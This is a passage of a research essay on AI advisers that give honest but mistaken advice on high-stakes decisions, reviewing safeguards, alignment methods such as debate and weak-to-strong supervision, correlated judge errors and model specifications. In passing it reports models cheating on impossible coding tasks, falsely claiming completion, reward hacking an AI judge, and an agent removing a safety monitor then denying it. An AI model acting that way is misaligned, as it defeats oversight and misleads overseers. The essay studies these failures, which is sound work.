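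Whether a shared model is better depends on how the treaty could fail. A shared model nearly halves the danger if the treaty collapses as soon as one side leaves. But if a government that still trusts the treaty could persuade the other to return, a shared model makes the worst case ten times as likely, because both governments would believe they had been betrayed. In practice their errors would be partly correlated, since each government would add its own secret intelligence and describe itself as the one under threat.

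Sharing a model also makes each side easier to predict. A government could ask its own copy of the model what it would advise the rival to do. That might help two sides that want to cooperate, but it could also help one exploit the other. In Payne's nuclear games, for instance, a rival could have exploited GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

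Independent analysis by human staff is the best-supported safeguard, although the evidence is indirect. In the Nvidia experiment, people's forecasts improved after they talked with peers but got worse after they talked with ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In the Chinese ship case, officials averted a confrontation by rechecking the chatbot's claims about the cargo. To keep the analysis independent, staff should write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. This takes time, which is scarce in a crisis, and many aides will be tempted to ask a chatbot first.

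The evidence is mixed on whether a second model that argues the other side would help. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the false beliefs a model had created, so a leader need not stay misled. But the researchers knew which model was misleading people. In a real dispute nobody would know this, and a persuasive second model could talk a leader out of correct advice. A leader can still use the second model to find points of disagreement for staff to check. The second model should see the original evidence as well as the first model's memo, since reviewing models can be misled by another model's favourable account of its own work.

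Scoring predictions is the only measure on this list that would directly show a leader how far to trust an adviser. A memo claiming that a rival is cheating could list what should happen within three months if the claim is true, such as large deliveries of chips to a particular site. Staff could record the probability given to each event and score it later. But no experiment described here tested whether keeping such a log improves leaders' decisions, and it could make them worse. When a leader asks about something new, a long run of good scores on short-term questions might encourage the overreliance that Lyell and Coiera found. Staff should therefore keep separate scores for different kinds of question.

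An archive of prompts can help investigators reconstruct what went wrong, which is one purpose of the Democrats' request to the White House. Showing the prompts to the leader before the decision may do more good. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about one of 60 British policy issues. Those who first saw its persuasive purpose and exact instructions were less persuaded on every issue, while a simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning also made people harder to persuade. A leader who saw that an aide had asked for "the evidence that our rival is cheating" would know to discount the answer. But if the aide asked a fair question and the AI got it wrong, the leader could not tell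 from the prompt.

A non-partisan reviewing body is still only a proposal. Finnveden's essay for Forethought suggests a government agency that would use AI to inform decisions, or check whether other agencies' AI was truth-seeking. Finnveden also wants people with different political loyalties each to have an expert institution they trust, which might require several. The agency could audit a model and its record before a crisis, but it would struggle to review a secret memo overnight, and a leader could ignore its findings.

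Weak oversight might even do harm by making people trust AI more than they should. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it came with some human control and with international oversight. That added trust is sensible if the overseers find errors, but if oversight is only a formality, the officers will rely more on advice that is no better than before.

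Requiring a human to decide is the safeguard with the least evidence that it catches errors. It makes someone accountable and gives them a chance to object, as Petrov did. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that overreliance erodes a user's real control over a system. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses a mathematical model of organisations to show that a more credible strategist needs less formal authority, because others already agree with its choices. This result is theoretical, but it fits the treaty example well, since the head of government had full authority to reject the memo and followed it anyway. A rule requiring a human decision would not have changed the outcome.

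## Which alignment research would prevent bad advice, and what does it miss?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could prevent some of the bad advice that AI systems give honestly. But most of its methods work only if a person or an AI already knows the right answer or can recognise it. Debate between AI systems is among the more promising methods because the judge doesn't need to know the answer in advance. None of the methods reliably catches a mistake that the adviser and its judges all make.

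Suppose the head of an AI company asks an AI adviser whether it is safe to continue a programme in which AI agents build their own, more powerful successor. The adviser has no hidden aims and says yes because it believes this is true, but the successor would in fact be dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, analyse a very similar case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. There, AI agents do the safety research on their successor and help to estimate the chance that it covertly pursues aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents never try to mislead anyone.

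| Method | What it assumes about the right answer | Effect on the adviser's honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters can recognise it | Removes only errors that raters notice |
| Written constitution | An AI judge can recognise it | May encourage caution, but adds no missing knowledge |
| Debate | One debater can find good reasons for it | Catches errors that a critic can spot and a judge can check |
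| Weak-to-strong generalisation | The stronger model already has the knowledge | Helps if the supervisors' errors follow no pattern |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The model represents it internally | Helps if the model knows more than its answer reflects |
| Interpretability | Researchers have other statements already labelled true or false | Might reveal that the adviser is guessing |
| Tests for deception | The model knows it | None, because the adviser isn't lying |

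### Human feedback and constitutions

Training on human feedback rewards the answers that raters prefer. It would prevent the error in the test case only if raters could recognise which of two safety assessments was sounder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training also changes which errors remain. Suppose an adviser makes 20 errors in every 100 assessments, and raters would notice 10 of them. If training removes those 10, the adviser is wrong half as often, but reviewers who notice the same kinds of errors as the raters will catch none of those that remain.

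Some failures are still easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by AI companies in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give AIs work that is harder to verify.

A developer can write a constitution, a set of principles that an AI judge uses to rate a model's answers. The ratings are the reward in training, so the principles can stand in for continuous human judgement, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes. A principle such as "say how sure you are" might lead an uncertain adviser to express its doubts. But the adviser in the test case has no doubts, and the AI judge may not have the correct answer either.

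In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge that decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the official answer. As training continued, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see this by checking the solutions against the official answers, which they had kept out of training. A company training an adviser on strategy this way would have no official answers to check against, so it would see only the rising reward. The judge was marking mathematics, not applying a constitution, but any AI judge that misses errors creates the same incentive.

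### Debate between AIs

Scalable oversight is research on methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge (a person or a weaker AI) picks the winner. In the test case, one system would argue for continuing the programme and the other for stopping it.

Kenton and colleagues also trained their model through debate. The model played two roles, writing a solution and then criticising it, and the judge voted eight times after reading both. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by exposing errors. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about

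(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The accuracy also lasted, which matters when nobody has the answers and so nobody can tell when to stop training.

But a critic can mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge. A 150-word objection may be enough to expose a bad step in a proof, but it's short for an argument that a whole safety programme depends on a mistaken assumption.

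Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the early history of supersonic aircraft. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

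When a single AI argued for one answer, people's accuracy didn't improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar result for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single AI lowered it by 1.3%. But Carro and colleagues made the single AI defend the wrong answer half the time, so their comparison understates how much an honest adviser would help.

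AI judges did not benefit as reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and their results suggest when a critic will help. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

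Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a company could get it cheaply. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test topics without checkable answers.

In the test case, a critic built from the same model as the adviser would probably agree that the programme is safe. A company could instead instruct one debater to argue for stopping and another to argue for continuing. Since those are the only two options, one debater would always be defending the right answer. But that debater can give only the reasons the model can generate, which may not include the one that matters.

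### Combining the evidence

Other forms of scalable oversight split a hard question into easier ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with doing this for a safety assessment. Some of the easier questions still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the successor. Combining the answers is also difficult when they depend on the same assumptions.

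A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. The company starts out thinking that the successor is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Ten studies then each favour "safe" by two to one. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to 0.1%. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies reveal nothing. The chance of danger is then about

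0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%.

An AI adviser could summarise every study accurately and still understate a danger a hundredfold. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods don't handle this problem satisfactorily.

Leading companies may not be using these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

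### Weak supervisors and strong students

In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The stronger model often outperforms its supervisor. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the usual assumption is that the stronger model already has the knowledge and the supervisor only needs to draw it out.

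Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisors make. Suppose they misjudge 20% of AI programmes. If those mistakes follow no pattern, the student can learn the rule behind the correct 80% and do better than its supervisors. But if the supervisors always misjudge programmes whose models behave well only during tests, the student will probably learn that mistake as part of the rule. The adviser in the test case could have learned its false belief this way.

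Supervisors are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a weak model trained on ordinary photographs to label distorted ones, then trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the stronger model ended up less accurate than the weak one.

Jeon and colleagues got better results by giving the student several supervisors and letting it learn which to trust. But the student starts by training only on examples where all the supervisors agree, so it could learn any mistake they share. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead proposes training a program to predict which of the supervisor's answers are correct and discarding the rest. That program needs to learn from cases with known answers, and there are none for a decision no company has faced before.

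### Looking inside the adviser

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when nobody can check the report. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. The AI might form good theories about the world, but its developers would see only its predicted prices.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that, because of censorship, withhold facts they already know. Three capable models had honesty scores below 30%, and both techniques tried on them made their answers notably more honest.

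Such elicitation methods could correct an honest error if the adviser knows a relevant fact but fails to use it. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI researcher that puts the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which could alert the model that it is being tested. An adviser might know that file names can reveal a test but not connect this with the safety results it is relying on. Elicitation can't correct the error if the adviser has no internal representation of the danger.

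Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. One of their tools is a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Researchers train probes on statements labelled true or false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement seems instead of whether the model believes it. In the test case, a probe that detected either of these would probably mark "the programme is safe" as true.

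A probe that also allows for ignorance would be more useful. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces one that accounts for statements a model has no knowledge of. Such a probe might warn the company if the adviser is guessing, but it would be less likely to help if the adviser firmly believes something false. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using interpretability to study how training carries over from one task to another. This might help developers predict whether a model trained on checkable questions will also show good judgement.

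Tests for deception deliberately leave out honest errors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a statement as a knowing falsehood only if the model believes it is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) excludes questions that the model normally gets wrong, because it aims to detect when a model contradicts something it knows.

These tests could at least help a company work out whether its adviser is lying or mistaken. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared a model that knew the truth but lied with one trained only on the wrong answers. Both gave the same false answers, but the lying model's internal activity was more complex by one measure. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger systems companies use as advisers. If it does, a detector could show that an adviser isn't lying, but a company might wrongly take this as evidence that the advice is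 correct.

### Does alignment research ignore honest error?

Some alignment research does address this risk. Bowkis and colleagues' paper is almost entirely about it. Google DeepMind's published safety approach leaves honest mistakes out of scope, but its lead author, Rohin Shah, also worked on the debate experiment. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help train models for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research and difficult value judgements.

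Some methods designed for deceptive AI also work on honest mistakes. For example, a critic can point out a flaw in an argument whether or not it is deliberate. Finnveden argues that scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and eliciting latent knowledge should help most in fields with poor feedback. These methods could also let people distrust an AI's unsupported claims while accepting claims whose supporting arguments they have spot-checked.

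That is a good reason to expect these methods to help with strategy, but the evidence so far comes from other subjects. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic, and Carro and colleagues used facts that researchers could look up.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Alignment research is weakest against errors that the adviser, its critic and its judges all make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

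Errors were more correlated among the most accurate leading models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but other models may be less likely to catch those that remain.

Using several copies of one model as judges adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test for groups of judges that all used the same Qwen3 model. Errors were still correlated when the groups mixed models from different families.

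Diversity among AI judges can still help. In some of Carro and colleagues' experiments, the judges discussed the answer as a group. When the judges were all alike, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. In diverse groups, the minorities that started with the wrong answer switched more often.

Human judges can also share the adviser's error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance through which many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. If two AIs trained on the physics of 1880 had debated whether the aether existed, the one arguing against it would have been right but would have had little evidence. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's special relativity. The company in the test case might get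 comparable evidence only by building the successor, and by then it could be too late to use that evidence.

People may also abandon their own correct doubts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that evaluators who believe an AI knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure these failures. Researchers could give an AI the records of a research project that ended after the model's training cutoff, ask it to continue the work, and compare its results with the human team's. They could also have one group hide errors in a set of papers and see whether another group finds them with AI help. These experiments would show how well a method catches errors that researchers already know about, but not whether it catches an error that everyone involved in the experiment also makes.

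### Why honest error gets less attention

One reason AI's strategic judgement may be neglected is the view that poor judgement is a capability problem that the market will solve. Finnveden advises people who want to improve AI's judgement to avoid work that greater computing power will make unnecessary or that companies already have strong reasons to do, such as building better agents. This makes sense for each project, but if everyone assumes that companies will improve strategic judgement, the work could go undone. Finnveden can equally imagine leading companies steadily improving their models as strategic analysts or using AI almost entirely for technical research.

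Supporters of the market view can point out that models trained mainly on checkable tasks have also become good writers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly. They therefore consider progress in writing weak evidence that models will learn to judge questions on which human opinion is unreliable.

There is also no standard benchmark for strategic judgement, so researchers who improve an AI adviser's judgement have no widely accepted way to prove it. Both Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. chose subjects with checkable answers because they needed to know when the judge was wrong. Finnveden thinks a good benchmark would attract more work, since researchers often keep trying to beat a benchmark for years.

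Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can recognise, from illegible ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem appears unsolved, but they may release it despite an illegible one. Researchers and funders tend to neglect illegible problems for the same reasons. A company's board, for example, can easily imagine an AI that lies to it, but would find it harder to grasp that ten good studies might all depend on one doubtful assumption.

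Dai argues that solving legible problems can even be harmful. Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it can rule out deception, which will take six years. Ruling out shared errors will take eight, but the company doesn't know about them, so it will release the AI two years too early. If extra research solves deception in three years, the release will be five years too early. If researchers instead convince the company that shared errors matter, it will wait the full eight years. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

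This argument assumes that leaders will wait for a solution once they recognise a problem. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok praised Hitler. The commenter also suggested that problems may be legible because they are important, in which case Dai's advice would draw researchers away from urgent work. Dai acknowledges another objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve some legible problems before less legible ones. The argument is also weaker for methods such as debate, which can expose both deliberate and honest errors.

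### Failures of ordinary competence

Researchers may also neglect these failures because they seem too stupid to take seriously. Kendiukhov (2026) argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that the field should study them more. In most well-known stories of AI disaster, a brilliant AI defeats a fairly competent civilisation, but real mistakes can be much cruder. At OpenAI, a bug reversed a model's reward, so training taught it to produce the most sexually explicit text possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

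*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* is mainly about moderately capable AI that has recognisably bad goals and that institutions fail to stop. Kendiukhov distinguishes this from both scheming by a very capable AI and slop. But the same institutional weaknesses could lead a company to accept bad advice, even when a method for catching the error exists. One of Kendiukhov's examples is a company that doesn't use a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

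*Slopworld 2035*, a fictional scenario with an accompanying analysis, is closer to the test case. In it, AI that is less intelligent than people destroys humanity through hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism.

One commenter on Kendiukhov's post argued that a disaster is much less likely to kill everyone if AI never becomes superintelligent, and that such a disaster might even halt AI development by disrupting chip factories or research labs. That could justify giving these failures less attention, but it applies less well to the test case, where an adviser with mediocre judgement leads a company to build a successor that may be extremely powerful.

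### Is "solve metaphilosophy" too broad?

Dai also wants AI to become better at philosophy, partly through progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people should solve philosophical problems. One item in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* is that AI will need philosophical competence to help with safety research. In the test case, a more philosophically competent adviser might notice that its evidence doesn't support its conclusion.

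One critic objected that this goal is too broad to guide research. The critic argued that almost any unsolved question could count as part of metaphilosophy, and that researchers can't make progress if they first need a method that gives the right answer to everything. The critic also worried that people might define a problem too broadly for anyone to solve, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as a pause in AI development.

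Another participant replied that narrowing the question too early would lead researchers back to the approaches they were trying to improve on. This participant thought at least one person in the field should work on metaphilosophy full time, in case the field's other plans rest on a basic mistake. The critic agreed that some work of this kind was worthwhile but still wanted it much narrower.

When someone else asked Dai for successes, Dai's examples included the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy, but Dai admitted that really good ones were hard to find.

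Both sides have a point. A broad goal can motivate research, but researchers can't tell from it which experiment to run. One narrower question is whether a model can recognise when several pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this by asking models to predict sets of related events, where treating the events as independent would give the wrong probabilities. This skill is only a small part of good judgement, but researchers could score the answers.

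## How should an AI answer someone facing a high-stakes decision?

When a leader asks an AI about a high-stakes decision, the AI may help most by first questioning how the leader is making it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) reaches this conclusion tentatively. The author invented four requests for advice, wrote the answers they hoped an AI would give, and compared these with real answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight to a detailed analysis, even when they should have recognized that they had too little information to give a useful one.

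### Should the company pause?

The first request comes from the chief executive of a leading AI company, whose safety team has noticed worrying behaviour in its newest model. The team can't show that the model is systematically deceptive, but can't rule it out either. The team wants the company to stop developing more capable models until researchers have better tools for studying models' inner workings. The chief executive has heard that two competitors are close behind and aren't pausing, and believes that the company has a better safety culture than they do.

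The author rated the models' answers "fairly bad". The models mostly analysed the strategic situation at length and recommended a course of action, but rarely challenged the decision process or mentioned biases.

In the author's preferred answer, the AI admits that it can't say which choice is right, then suggests options between pausing and continuing. The company could publish its findings even if it carries on. The chief executive could call the heads of rival companies, who may privately share these worries, instead of relying on rumours. The company could also take its evidence to the government, or pause for 90 days with set criteria for resuming.

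An extra option can change the best decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive. Continuing is worth 5 if the model is safe, because a careful company keeps its lead, and −100 if it is deceptive. Pausing indefinitely is worth 0. Continuing is then worth

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5,

so a chief executive with only these two options should pause. Now suppose that a 90-day pause costs 2 and gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting any deception, with no false alarms. If the company resumes unless they find some, the short pause is worth

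0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 0.5,

which beats both alternatives. But if the researchers have only a 50% chance of detecting deception, the short pause is worth −2.5 and the indefinite one is best. To recommend the short pause, the adviser would have to judge how well the investigation would work.

The author also wants the AI to ask what would make the chief executive pause even if rivals didn't, and to suggest publishing the answer. The chief executive will find it harder to raise a limit after a bad test result if the limit is already public. With only the original two options, pausing is better once the chance of deception exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, though, so a practical limit would have to be something people can observe, such as the model hiding an ability from its testers.

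The limit partly guards against bias. The belief that one's own company is the careful one is flattering and hard to verify. Years of work towards a goal and a dislike of losing to competitors can also make pausing feel harder than it should. The author would have the AI point out these biases and explain that anyone in the job would face them. The AI would then ask whether the chief executive should be deciding alone, and suggest consulting the board, outside auditors and respected people who would say if the decision was a mistake.

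The chief executive may well ask the company's own AI, which the scenario leaves out. If that is the model under suspicion, its advice is worth little, because a deceptive model might have a reason to argue for continuing. A rival's model would avoid this problem, but the rival would benefit if the company paused.

### When the leader overrules the adviser

Another scenario shows what the AI should do when the user rejects its advice. A senior executive at OpenAI is about to meet the heads of four teams, who all want more computing power for the next three months. AI now does most of the company's intellectual work, so the executive is in effect deciding how many workers each team gets. The author found that the models' answers were too opinionated and focused too much on the details of the teams' plans.

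In the preferred answer, the AI asks whether such a decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. The executive replies that there is no time for a longer process. The AI accepts this, recommends a meaningful increase for the alignment team, and discloses that it is considering the benefit to society as well as OpenAI's near-term priorities.

The executive then dismisses the team's worries as science fiction, says that the company has never had an important alignment failure, and asks how to justify giving the team very little. The AI says once that it disagrees, noting that many experts and some of OpenAI's leaders take the risk seriously. It then helps the executive explain the decision honestly. Under the author's draft rules, an AI should help with a decision it disagrees with unless helping would break its rules against causing harm.

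An AI adviser that defers to the user's decision should still correct the user's facts. The preferred answer never challenges the claim about past failures, although that is the part the AI could most easily check. An adviser asked the same question in late October 2026 could have cited OpenAI's statement that month that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

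### How strong is the evidence?

The author spent only a couple of days on the project and calls the conclusions very tentative. The same person wrote the four requests, decided what a good answer would contain and judged the models' answers. No one scored the answers blind (without knowing which model wrote them). Developers have released newer models since April 2026.

In a stronger test, experienced board members and officials would rate the answers, including the author's own, without knowing who wrote them. They might prefer the models' detailed analysis. Even if they didn't, researchers would need to test whether the preferred answers lead to better decisions. The author would also want to check that an AI trained this way doesn't become less helpful with ordinary requests.

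### What developers ask of their models

The author turned these preferences into draft text for a model specification, a developer's published account of how its models should behave. Few independent guides to writing a specification exist, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Much of the draft is compatible with the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

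OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The revised Spec asks a model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't take a side just because it thinks the user wants it to.

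One passage in the revised Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), comes close to the advice for the chief executive. It says a model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully, and may raise these points, such as that the user could regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people when they are being foolish but letting them go ahead.

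The documents differ more on whether the AI should recommend a choice. Forethought's draft says it should if the user asks for one and has given enough context. OpenAI's previous Model Spec (2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved answer leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings began to change, while a plain "yes" counts as a violation. That may be sensible after a one-line question about a relationship, but a head of government who has supplied a full intelligence file needs to know which option the AI leans towards and why.

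Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to an outside summary with the same title, under its honesty standards, Claude should be truthful, calibrated and non-manipulative, and should avoid "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble. These standards would support telling the chief executive about the biases. However, Anthropic notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, so a government with a custom-built adviser can't assume that all of it applies.

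Forethought's draft has no instruction for an AI adviser to say how sure it is, although in Forethought's preferred answer to the chief executive, the AI admits that it doesn't know what is right. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both cover this. A leader making an irreversible decision would need to know how confident the adviser is as much as they would need it to challenge the process.

A model may not follow even a well-written specification, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. The chief executive's question could make a better example, because both pausing and continuing carry real dangers.

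### Would leaders put up with it?

A leader who asks for a recommendation and gets questions about the process may ignore the AI or switch to one that answers. Even a fairly discerning AI could challenge people too often, because most questions aren't momentous. Suppose a leader asks 1,000 questions, 10 of them about momentous decisions. If the AI challenges the process in 9 of those 10 cases and in 5% of the other 990, fewer than one in six of its challenges will be justified. If the 5% fell to 0.5%, almost two-thirds would be justified.

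The draft tries to prevent this by having the AI need a stronger reason to challenge the user when the stakes are low. The AI should also consider whether the user would be grateful for the challenge, either immediately or in hindsight. If the user has asked a clear question and given enough context, the AI should answer it. For example, in the conversation with the OpenAI executive, the AI questions the process once and then gives a recommendation.

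Part of the problem remains, because the draft tells the AI to hold back if the user would find a challenge frustrating. The leaders most attached to a narrow view of their choices will often be the most frustrated. The hindsight test could justify challenging them anyway, but users usually rate answers right away. Training on those ratings would teach the AI to avoid frustrating people, for the same reason it teaches sycophancy. Developers could ask users for a second rating months later.

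The preferred answer to the chief executive may contain more than a busy leader can absorb. Its five groups of points include four new options, several biases and a question about how the chief executive is coping. A shorter answer, with one challenge and a provisional recommendation, might have more effect.

A fixed rule to question every big decision could also have side effects. In a passage of its constitution quoted in Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?*, Anthropic warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Similarly, an AI trained always to say "consult your board" might learn to avoid responsibility for its advice. Anthropic prefers to rely mostly on good judgement, with only a few rules, but that makes the adviser's behaviour harder for outsiders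 to check.

### Whose values does the adviser raise?

The author also wants an AI to mention important benefits or harms to society that the user has overlooked. In another scenario, a US senator's aide must recommend two or three priorities from about a dozen health bills. The senator wants bills that can pass and that will be popular at home. The author's preferred answer recommends bills that meet these criteria, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither but could matter enormously in another pandemic. A couple of the models mentioned the bill's impact, but only in passing.

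A human colleague might make the same remark, but a widely used AI could make it to aides in dozens of offices in the same week. Its developer would then have influenced the legislative agenda without lobbying anyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects the related idea that models should independently pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people.

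In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and an answer that first demands an ethical justification is a violation. The remark about the pandemic bill is milder than such a demand, because the aide gets a full answer first and the AI openly labels the remark as a separate point. Forethought's draft requires this openness, and bars the AI from pretending that such a point answers the question or from raising it manipulatively.

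An AI that is open with the aide can still favour one set of priorities through the points it chooses to raise. It would do so if it always mentioned pandemics but never the national debt, even if each remark were honest. The choice matters because any bill the aide adds to a short list takes another bill's place. One safeguard is to use only reasons that people with very different beliefs would accept. *What should go in a model spec?* lists this among its criteria, and the draft likewise tells the AI to be more willing to disagree on uncontroversial grounds such as the common good and proper process. Saying nothing isn't entirely neutral either, since the aide may never learn that the bill matters.

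In some jobs, the AI shouldn't volunteer its own concerns. *What should go in a model spec?* gives the example of an altruistic journalist who covers a dispute between a company and activists. If the journalist spends more time with the activists and tells the story their way, readers may be misled and will have good reason to trust journalism less. A mediator between two governments would also lose trust if it favoured one side. A developer could let users turn off the AI's habit of volunteering concerns, but training is imprecise, and some of the habit might persist.

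Publishing the rule makes abuse easier to detect. If a company promised impartiality but secretly trained its model to favour certain bills, an employee who exposed this could point to the broken promise. Outsiders could also give the model matched requests, some involving a neglected left-wing bill and others a neglected right-wing one, and compare how often the model mentions each.

The objection applies much less to questions about process. Asking the chief executive who else should be involved, or whether a rumour is true, favours no party and promotes few contested values. Developers could therefore adopt the draft's process questions first and test its ethical remarks more carefully.

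### Polite and wrong

An AI adviser could follow the whole draft and still give bad advice. It could ask the head of government about other options, point out likely biases, suggest consulting the cabinet, and then wrongly conclude that the rival is cheating. Its careful manner might make that conclusion more convincing.

Good questions can still reduce the damage from a wrong answer, because they may lead the head of government to ask for inspections before withdrawing, or to consult people who catch the error. But those people would have to form their own views instead of just asking the same AI.

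More consultation isn't always better. If a rival really is about to attack, an adviser that recommends another month of review could cause the disaster it is trying to prevent. The AI therefore has to judge how much time there is as well as how much is at stake.

The AI also has to recognise when a decision is high-stakes. In the computing-power scenario, an AI that still thought of computing power as equipment would mistake the meeting for an ordinary budget discussion. It could be honest, tactful and respectful of the executive's authority, and help prepare for the meeting without asking whether three months of the company's main workforce should depend on that meeting.

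## What is being built to improve AI judgement and human understanding?

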